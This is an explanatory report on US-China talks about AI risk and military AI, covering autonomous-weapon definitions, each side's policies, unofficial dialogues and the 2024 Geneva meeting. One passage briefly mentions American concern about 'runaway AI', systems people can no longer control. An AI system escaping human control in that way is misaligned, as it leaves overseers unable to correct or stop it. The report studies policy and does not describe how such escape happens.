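# US-China talks on AI risk and military AI: the 2024 meetings, why they stalled, and how they resumed in 2026

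## Military AI, nuclear command and each government's position before the talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in a single sentence that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round of talks followed under Biden or in Donald Trump's first year back in office, and both governments began describing AI as a race. Talks resumed in 2026. In September the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and reports of an oral understanding on military decisions followed in November. The positions each government had put in writing before Geneva partly explain why they agreed on so little, stopped meeting, and returned to the subject two years later.

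### What armed forces use AI for

Military AI means any AI that armed forces use. Much of it is not part of a weapon, such as software that plans supplies, sorts surveillance footage or suggests which targets a commander should look at first. The Pentagon had more than 300 AI projects in development in 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Israel's military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports, and many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, played down the US military's use of AI in targeting in a November 2026 talk. He said that developing targets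 still relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and human-led investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*.

Military AI systems vary widely in how much they do on their own. Suppose, for example, that an air force wants to use an armed drone to destroy an enemy radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles.

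In some cases, the software only advises. For example, it might compare satellite pictures with intercepted radio signals and mark a probable radar on a hillside. An officer then checks the evidence, chooses that radar as the target and sends a drone. The drone may well steer itself over the last stretch, but its only target is the one the officer chose. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous.

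An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can attack without prior approval, but a person can intervene to stop it. For example, a drone carrying a library of radar signals could patrol a valley and begin its dive when it detects a match, while an operator watches on a screen and can call it off. The operator's ability to veto the attack depends on the radio link and how many seconds there are to act.

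If the enemy jams the drone's link to its crew, or the designers never fitted one, the drone searches for a matching target and dives at it without human control. The crew may learn only afterwards which radar it hit, or whether it hit a radar at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants new treaty rules, objects on this ground. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where.

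Israel's Harpy, an autonomous drone that loiters until it detects a radar and then dives on it, is more than thirty years old, and China bought some in the 1990s. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, as a Pentagon official noted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

Under the definitions in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on the order a person gives, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. If an operator orders a drone to hit a particular radar on a hillside, the operator has selected the target and the drone is semi-autonomous. If the order is to hit any radar of a certain model in the valley, the drone is autonomous even though a human wrote the order and launched it, because a type of target is too general to count as the operator's selection. The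 United States defended this approach in a paper for UN talks, arguing that a definition based on "levels" of autonomy or on technical criteria might soon be obsolete.

However, the definition leaves out software that recommends targets but is not itself part of a weapon, so the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons don't cover it, even if the officer using it approves every recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definitions to rewriting them, but starts from the same complaint that there is no agreement on what the term "autonomous weapon" means.

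### The American rules

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The version in force when the talks began was Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

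Judgment over the use of force does not have to mean a decision about each strike. A commander who knows that a valley holds only military radars, confines a drone to it for an hour and launches could plausibly claim to have exercised enough judgment without approving any target. The directive does require the weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

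Under the directive, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development can begin: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before troops can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials must be satisfied that the weapon has passed a legal review, that testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to fool it, and that trained operators can understand its controls and switch its functions off.

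Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles, provided they fire at objects such as incoming missiles and not at people. The radar drone must be reviewed even if an operator supervises it, because it is used to attack. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense and other reporters on the day the directive came out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Arms Control Association, a disarmament group, complained that the Pentagon had again not explained "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text.

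There is a decent case for leaving the phrase open, because a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile needs a different amount of human attention from a drone that patrols a valley for an hour. US delegates have long resisted fixed thresholds for this reason, and did so again in Geneva in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. But the vagueness probably matters less to a rival government than the secrecy. The Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon when DefenseScoop (2023) asked, so Beijing has only Washington's word that the reviews ever block one.

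An administration can also rewrite this procedure. In June 2026 Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately trigger such accidents in hastily fielded systems. Michael was still using the same vocabulary in November, when he insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level", the Hindustan Times reported.

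The Biden administration made a firmer promise about nuclear command and control, the system of people, sensors, computers and communications that detects an attack, informs leaders and carries their orders to the forces. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, it pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In US targeting doctrine, "human in the loop" describes systems "in which a human initiates actions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This is a stricter standard than having a human only monitor the system. But the pledge was unilateral, a later president could drop it, and China had made no equivalent promise in public.

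Washington then offered its own practices to everyone else. A US official had already told the UN talks in December 2021 that a non-binding code of conduct would be better than a treaty, as SpaceWar reported. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department published something close to one, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Much of it is Pentagon policy in international dress. States should:

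- review new military AI for its legality, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses;
- reduce unintended bias, and train the people who rely on the systems to understand their limits;
- give each system well-defined uses and test it for those uses;
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

The February text also asked states to maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version that the State Department reissued that November for other governments to endorse omitted this clause. Biden and Xi would affirm the same idea in Lima a year later, but the one multilateral text that Washington was promoting no longer included it. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

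### China's papers and the five traits

*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016) backed a legally binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and whose members decide by consensus. In April 2018, the Chinese delegation went further and supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though states would remain free to develop and build them. In a paper for the same session, China described these weapons by five traits, and almost no weapon in any arsenal would have all five.

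China's December 2021 paper covered military AI in general. In it, China asked states, especially major powers, to develop the technology prudently, keep weapons under human control, and refrain from seeking absolute military advantage or using AI to pursue hegemony. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed the paper as "gibberish" because readers could not tell from it whether China meant to build autonomous weapons. That is a fair criticism of the text, but Horowitz would likewise say that Directive 3000.09 does not prevent anyone from building anything.

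China gave more detail the next year. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) described such weapons as both a humanitarian concern and "a tool to maintain national security". It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" systems and regulate "acceptable" ones. It defined unacceptable systems by the same five traits China had listed in 2018. The comparison below applies those traits to the radar drone in its most independent form, with no operator watching.

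| Trait | What China means by it | The radar drone acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive charge, and the means, to kill | Has it |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Has it, if the task begins at launch |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the weapon once it has started | Has it only if there is no abort command of any kind |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Lacks it, since it attacks only matching signals |
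| Evolution | Learns by itself in use and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Lacks it, if its software stays fixed after launch |

The drone has at most three of the five traits, so the ban China suggests would not cover it. That ban applies only to systems "with all of the five characteristics". Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the UN talks, also reports that China presents the traits as a package, unlike other states' proposals. Some of those proposals would outlaw any lethal weapon that operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and a drone with no abort command might well be illegal under them. Under China's proposal, a manufacturer whose weapon met all five conditions could escape the ban by adding a stop button. China also calls its list open-ended, so more conditions could narrow the ban further.

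Few weapons, if any, seem likely to fall under the ban. Commanders are unlikely to want a weapon that cannot be stopped and kills regardless of target, since it would be as dangerous to their own side as to the enemy. The law of war already forbids attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, so the fourth trait limits the ban to weapons whose use would be unlawful anyway.

China defends drawing the line there by arguing that general prohibitions could undermine states' legitimate defence, because autonomy at one step of an attack does not make the whole attack indiscriminate. It cites the protocol on blinding lasers, which bans one plainly repugnant weapon, as the model to follow. A narrow ban is easier to pass by consensus, but it would leave out nearly every weapon that the other delegations came to Geneva to discuss.

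China is oddly strict about which weapons count as "acceptable". They must always be under human control, and humans must be able to suspend them "at any time". The radar drone without a link fails that test too, so it is neither "unacceptable" nor "acceptable". A large share of the weapons people worry about would fall into the same gap. China would let each country decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons. In practice that is close to the American position, in which a government reviews its own weapons and outsiders have to trust the result. Neither country's rules help with nuclear weapons. China wrote its proposal for a convention on conventional arms, and the proposal does not mention nuclear weapons.

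### What each side feared

In the summary of its 2018 AI strategy, the Pentagon wrote that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI, "including in applications that raise questions regarding international norms and human rights", and that these investments threatened to erode America's military advantages. The fear of an opponent with fewer scruples has persisted through several administrations. In the 2026 memorandum, the White House accuses unnamed competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This fear also gives the United States a reason to loosen its own rules. NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 warns that adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

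China worried more about American power than about American scruples. In its 2019 defence white paper, it accused the United States of innovating "in pursuit of absolute military superiority" and of undermining global strategic stability. In the 2021 paper, China urged against seeking absolute military advantage without naming a country, but after the white paper it was clear that it meant the United States.

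These fears call for different remedies. Washington proposed rules of conduct, which are a sensible answer if the danger is that the other side will hand too much to machines. Such rules do little to stop the other side from getting too far ahead, and could even protect the leader's position. China wanted restraint in the pursuit of advantage itself, and Beijing saw the limits Washington placed on chip sales to China in October 2022 as the opposite of such restraint.

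## November 2023 to May 2024, from the Woodside summit to the Geneva meeting

### The unofficial talks

Scholars and former officials from the two countries had been discussing military AI for more than four years before their governments first held talks on AI. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings Track 2, or Track 1.5 when serving officials attend. Talks between government delegations are Track 1. The Brookings Institution think tank in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run the best-documented unofficial dialogue since October 2019.

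The dialogue began at a Tsinghua forum that July, when Brookings scholars asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could discuss AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, gave this account in the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* (2025), a panel discussion among participants. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue on the American side, said on the same panel that he had worried about an arms race in which each government builds up because the other does, while the two have very little contact on the subject. He also hoped that any norms the two countries worked out would spread to others, as he thought norms against nuclear proliferation had.

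Colin Kahl, who by then had led the American team for a couple of years, is a former under secretary of defence for policy. Tsinghua drew on a pool of nearly thirty experts, though not all of them came to every meeting. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, paid for the work. The teams met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

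In the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other on how it thought AI systems fail. Meserole rates these among the most useful things the dialogue produced, because American officials who believe the Chinese don't understand how AI can go wrong will expect China to field it without safeguards, and will be tempted to skimp on their own to keep up. A memo from the Chinese team listing the ways AI systems can fail gives those officials less reason to do so. However, it only shows what Chinese scholars know, and the Chinese army may not share their understanding.

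Later the teams played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, who designed many of them, wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. In some games, Chinese and American players sat on the same team and tried to stop a mistake by an AI-enabled weapon from escalating. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios. People tend to write about the danger that worries them most, so Schneider learned something from how the two sides' choices differed.

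The teams' longest project was a glossary. Xiao said they drew encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, published in 2022 after ten years of hard discussion. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed their first six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". Ryan Hass and Kahl explained in the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, that the teams had compared what each government's own agencies had published rather than looking for shared definitions. China Daily therefore overstated the result a little when it called it a shared glossary that gives experts a common framework.

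That was probably the more useful exercise, because under China's narrow five-trait definition, the two governments could sign the same sentence about "autonomous weapons" and be bound to very different things. But Schneider pointed out that although Washington had published its policies on military AI and discussed them openly, the American team was still waiting for comparable public statements from the Chinese side.

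Hass and Kahl listed three points on which the teams had agreed by then. AI-enabled weapons should comply with the law of war, in particular the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep civilian harm proportionate. They should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Xiao said the experts had also discussed how AI systems identify targets, what data they learn from and how to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, but neither she nor Kahl claimed that the teams had agreed on these topics.

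A second group discussed the engineering in more detail. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described it in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). When Shanahan joined around 2020, the participants were drafting definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and were talking past each other. For example, where an American wrote "system", the Chinese text might have a word that translates as "platform".

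In one of this group's exercises, an imaginary country's weapon hits another's aircraft and kills the pilot. The first country insists that the attack was unintended and that the algorithm malfunctioned. The players quickly saw that between rivals as tense as the United States and China, nobody would believe this, even if it was true, unless the country had already done a great deal to show how it tested its weapons. A former senior US official in the group called this an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had arrived wanting to discuss broad principles.

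The group therefore turned to standards for testing. It also drafted standards for investigating accidents, because neither country would let the other's investigators in, and each would want some assurance that a faulty weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed. The discussions could be rough. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75%. The Americans asked whether a one-in-four chance of an accident was acceptable. The official, who may have been joking, asked what the harm would be, "One dead American?"

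Participants in both dialogues think the talks influenced their governments. Kahl said with some pride that in Lima, Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle on nuclear decisions. An anonymous participant in the Thailand group told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the agenda of the 2023 summit without unofficial talks, because officials on both sides first had to feel comfortable recommending it to their leaders. David Edelman, a member of the Brookings team who has worked in government, was more modest in the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026). He said that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, and that unofficial talks let them see where policies might overlap while keeping total deniability.

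All of this testimony comes from people with a reason to believe that their work mattered. The US government did not need scholars to suggest the nuclear principle, which had been in its own Nuclear Posture Review since October 2022, but they could offer a reason to think that Beijing might accept it. The Pentagon's policy and technology offices did meet the American members of the Thailand group before the trip and planned to hear from them afterwards. But most participants in unofficial talks on AI in recent years have been foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry, according to China-US Focus, a website on US-China relations.

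### The Woodside summit

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. Four days earlier, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, a South China Morning Post article by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, had reported that a "landmark agreement" was coming. It cited two unnamed sources who said the presidents would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons such as drones and from the control of nuclear warheads.

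Observers doubted there would be a pledge, and Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, said he would be "shocked" by one. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations* (2023), he wrote that he had heard instead about a possible working group on AI, which the Chinese side also wanted to use to complain about American technology controls. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) pointed out that there was no sign either government would accept a binding limit on its own AI. American law arguably prevents a president from making such a commitment without Congress.

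The nuclear half of the supposed pledge was also a delicate subject for the United States. Two days before the summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's ambassador for arms control, explained why her department had cut the clause on human control of nuclear weapons from its Political Declaration on military AI. She said many governments had welcomed the clause in consultations, but the subject needed much more discussion, and she did not want the clause to become a "stumbling block" for states that might otherwise endorse the text.

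The pledge was not among the three results Biden announced at his press conference that evening, which were cooperation against fentanyl, renewed contacts between the two armed forces, and a meeting of experts on the risks and safety of AI. The White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023) contains three sentences on AI. Biden said the aim was to determine "what's dangerous and what's acceptable", and did not mention weapons in connection with AI. It remains unclear whether the newspaper's sources were wrong or described a deal that fell through. The presidents' Lima statement a year later covered only the nuclear half of the pledge.

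The commitments on military contacts were much more specific. The governments agreed to resume high-level communication between their armed forces, the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks, meetings on safety at sea, and telephone calls between regional commanders. The two countries' top generals spoke in December, and a Chinese delegation was at the Pentagon on 9 January 2024, as Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reported. Neither government connected these meetings with the talks on AI. Military AI therefore had no clear place in either channel from the start, since AI was not on the published agenda of the military talks and the AI talks made no provision for officers to take part.

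Each government published its own readout, a summary that the other side did not have to agree to. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the two governments.

The Chinese version treats AI mainly as an opportunity. According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi proposed five "pillars" for the relationship. He put AI under the third, mutually beneficial cooperation, alongside trade, agriculture and climate change. Talks about dangerous technology would have fit more naturally under the second, managing disagreements. The ministry also reported that Biden was ready to strengthen cooperation with China on AI, but the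 White House did not mention any such offer.

Both governments' accounts of the summit covered technology controls separately from AI. Xi complained that export controls and sanctions hurt China's legitimate interests, and that stifling its technological progress was a way to contain it. Biden said he would keep taking the steps needed to stop others from using advanced American technology against the United States. This dispute fell outside the AI talks if they were about safety, as Washington described them, but was hard to exclude if they were about cooperation on technology, as Beijing described them.

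### Six months of preparation

In January 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met in Bangkok and agreed to hold the first meeting, according to Sun and Liu's *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024). That month, in the Brookings Institution's *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, Graham Webster and Hass urged both governments to settle on a few concrete, tractable issues beforehand. They warned that without common objectives, the new channel could become a place for the "ritual airing of grievances".

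In April, Hass and Kahl proposed that the officials discuss how to keep AI-enabled weapons from causing an escalation that neither side intended, which was the unofficial dialogue's speciality. Their agenda also covered AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, AI help for people who want to release dangerous pathogens, and faked videos that interfere in elections. In early May, a State Department official urged China to match the American promise on nuclear weapons, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

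The officials who briefed reporters just before the meeting were more cautious. They said the two sides would exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems but reach no agreements. One official declined to comment when asked whether the two sides might promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. In CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters story, an official said American rules to protect technology were "not up for negotiation", and neither was joint research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The American delegation planned to complain about China's use of AI, including by its armed forces.

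One official justified the meeting by comparing it to Cold War talks with the Soviet Union, in which rivals had discussed how to avoid a nuclear war. Another told the South China Morning Post (2024) that more countries would trust the American approach to AI if they saw Washington engaging seriously with Beijing on safety. The United States could serve this second purpose just by attending.

### The Geneva meeting

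The delegations met at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. They talked for seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to Bloomberg's *Seven hours in Geneva hotel highlights US-China struggle on AI*, which The Japan Times also carried.

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center chaired the meeting for the United States. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. The two governments named the same agencies in their accounts of the meeting.

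| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | National Security Council; State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| Technology and industry | Department of Commerce | Ministry of Science and Technology; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Cyberspace Administration; National Development and Reform Commission |
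| Armed forces | None | None |

Neither list includes a defence ministry. The American list also omits the Department of Energy, which builds the country's nuclear warheads, and the Chinese list omits the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces.

The two governments' accounts of the Geneva meeting both named AI risks and how to manage them, and China's added global governance and economic development. Neither used the word "military", which makes it hard to accept the claim in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) that the meeting focused on military applications of AI. Military matters did come up in some form. Bloomberg reported that both delegations stressed a shared desire to avoid a nuclear war triggered by computer, and the Americans had said in advance that they would raise the Chinese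 army's growing interest in AI.

But the officials who raised these matters did not run any armed forces. They could exchange assurances about nuclear weapons and report back what the other side had said. Probably no one in the room could have agreed on how a drone should behave when its radio link fails, or on how either air force would investigate an accident. The retired generals and scholars in Thailand were the ones discussing such questions that month.

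The Commerce Department also attended. It housed the new US AI Safety Institute, which gave it a good reason to be there, but it wrote and enforced the export controls too, which the Americans had said they would not discuss.

### What each government published

The two readouts agree that the meeting was constructive and that AI carries risks, and on little else.

| | US readout | Chinese readout |
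|---|---|---|
| What the talks were about | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other matters of concern to each side |
| The complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on China in AI |
| Who should make global rules | A global consensus that AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy; the UN is not mentioned | The UN in the leading role |
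| Why keep talking | To manage competition responsibly | To carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The White House did not specify in its text what misuse it meant. Translations of the Chinese complaint differ. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy that reproduced the ministry's text, used "restrictions and pressure", as did most Western reports. The state broadcaster CGTN translated the same words as "restrictions and repression" in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government's English website carried. The Chinese verb is closer to "repression", so most English readers saw the milder translation.

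The two governments were closer on the United Nations than they appeared. Both had sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI in March, and China said in its readout that it was willing to work with the United States on a global framework. But China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for that work, while the United States had focused on texts that it drafted itself and invited others to join, such as the Political Declaration. In the UN, China can expect support from many developing countries that have no part in writing American declarations. The White House had those countries in mind too, and in its readout it mentioned the benefits of AI "for developing and developed countries alike".

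*In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, Keaten and Chan's Associated Press story, reported that the US called the talks "candid and constructive" and that Beijing had rebuked Washington. Webster and Hass had warned in January about a forum for airing grievances, and in May each government publicized a grievance it had raised.

### Runaway AI and export controls

A fuller account of the meeting appeared in May 2026 in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Four people who had attended said that the Americans arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI, meaning systems that people can no longer control, as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

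Sullivan, who had authorised the American effort, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The United States was ahead in AI and had already barred China from buying the best chips, so a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether talks about the dangers of very powerful AI were meant to serve the same purpose as the chip ban.

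Other evidence supports parts of the attendees' account well. China published its complaint about restrictions at the time, and China-US Focus also reported that the Chinese representatives had sought to reverse the tightening limits on technology. The claim that the Chinese thought runaway AI far-fetched fits what some Chinese scholars said in public. In the Brookings discussion of January 2025, Hass said the Chinese team had been more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would equal or surpass human cognitive abilities. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar from Shanghai, replied that the current technical path would not lead to AGI. If AGI is remote, most of what the Americans had come to Geneva to discuss is remote too. Dong Ting of Tsinghua thought the two sides differed partly for philosophical reasons and partly for commercial ones, since Chinese start-ups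 have to earn money sooner than American ones and so concentrate on useful products.

But Xiao told the same panel that Chinese scientists were fiercely debating AGI and that some strongly believed it was coming. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was ever as uninterested as it claimed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese laboratories had fallen behind because they lacked computing power, not by choice. If he is right, China's indifference in Geneva was partly a bargaining position, and export controls were a natural subject for bargaining because they contributed to the shortage of computing power.

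The rest of the newspaper's account warrants caution. The four attendees spoke anonymously two years after the event, and the former officials it quoted had served under Biden. The article includes no account from a Chinese participant. Bloomberg reported within weeks of the meeting that the two sides had stressed a shared fear. The "high hopes" are also a little hard to reconcile with a briefing at which officials promised no results, though governments often lower expectations in public while keeping them high in private.

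Sullivan's account is less harsh than that of the four attendees. He believes Xi and Wang Yi authorised the talks because they were convinced in principle that the two countries had to cooperate on AI. But he thinks they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take years. On that view, a first meeting spent mostly on complaints was a slow start and not necessarily a failure.

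### Were the delegations mismatched?

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the conversation drifted from AI risks into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts, led by Chhabra and Center, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. They recommend that both countries bring senior officials and specialists next time.

The published lists support only part of this. China's delegation included its science ministry, its industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services. Judging by the agencies alone, it had more technical expertise than the US delegation, which included one department from outside the foreign-policy agencies. Chhabra and Center had technology in their job titles, but they worked in national security and diplomacy, and neither attended as an engineer. The governments did not publish the names of the other members,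 so outsiders cannot tell how many people on either side had ever tested an AI model.

The Americans put the talks under officials responsible for technology, while the Chinese put them under the official responsible for relations with the United States. This made sense for Beijing, because Xi had presented AI at Woodside as one part of a pillar of the whole relationship, and the department that manages the relationship took it up. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, still regards making AI a "standing item" in dialogue between the two governments as the main achievement of Geneva. Someone who sees the talks that way would find it strange to discuss AI safety with the Americans without raising US actions against China's AI industry.

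Rivalry between Chinese agencies may also help explain why the foreign ministry led the delegation. Geopolitechs wrote in reply to a reader that the agencies were still competing for leadership on AI, both at home and abroad, and that one would probably end up coordinating the others without being in charge of them. The foreign ministry could play that role in talks with a foreign government. Geopolitechs also said that China's top "AI security" issue in global governance was probably its right to develop AI under American restrictions, ahead of the danger of someone using AI to build nuclear or biological weapons. If so, a delegation of engineers would have had the same instructions as the diplomats.

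The unofficial talks are also evidence against the mismatch theory. Their members were also mostly foreign-policy and military people, yet they agreed on human control of nuclear decisions. They had the advantages of meeting repeatedly, exchanging papers in advance and having dinner together. None of them had to defend an export rule, and their governments could disown anything they said.

Hass blames poor preparation. In the Brookings Institution podcast he called the Biden administration's one attempt at official talks "shambolic", because the diplomats had not done the groundwork and the two sides came with different expectations about the agenda and what they could achieve. He is not a neutral judge, having spent years on a dialogue that supplies this kind of groundwork, but his explanation fits the evidence better. The two governments had described the talks differently since the evening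 of the Woodside summit. Bishop had reported before the summit that Beijing wanted to use the talks to complain about technology controls, and the Americans announced just before Geneva that those controls were not negotiable. More specialists would have improved the discussion of risk, but they could not have made up for the two governments' failure, over six months, to agree on the meeting's purpose.

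RSIS was less critical at the time, seeing a meeting between mid-level officials as a positive sign when relations were so tense. It expected export controls to remain a source of friction in any later talks. Neither government gave a date for a second meeting.

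## June to November 2024, the missing second round and the Lima statement

### China suspends arms-control talks

Two months after Geneva, China called off separate talks on arms control and non-proliferation. Officials from the two countries had met in Washington on 6 November 2023, and the Americans had since complained that Beijing would not agree to another meeting. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that China had "decided to hold off discussion" of a new round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). Lin said China remained willing to talk, but only if Washington respected its "core interests".

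*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages for Taiwan that Washington had approved since the November meeting, worth $75 million to $360 million each. The last, approved on 18 June, consisted of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Congress had also set aside $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan in April. The State Department replied to Lin that China's decision "undermines strategic stability".

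Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended nuclear arms control talks. The Biden administration offered Taiwan $80 million in military financing in August 2023, but Chinese officials still came to Washington that November. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks.

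Lin did not mention the AI talks, and the two governments were still cooperating on AI at the United Nations. That summer the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI, and China had co-sponsored an American one in March. A US official later said the bilateral discussions had made both possible. The Geneva meeting can't have contributed to the March resolution because it took place in May, though the preparations for it may have helped.

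### Sullivan's visit to Beijing

Jake Sullivan arrived in Beijing on 27 August, the first US national security adviser to visit China in eight years. He spent more than 11 hours with Wang Yi over two days, then met Xi and General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), published on 28 August, reported that the two sides had agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The next evening Yang Tao, who had led China's delegation in Geneva, told reporters the same thing. CGTN's *Xi-Biden interaction, red lines and agreements* (2024) translated the timing he gave as "in due course".

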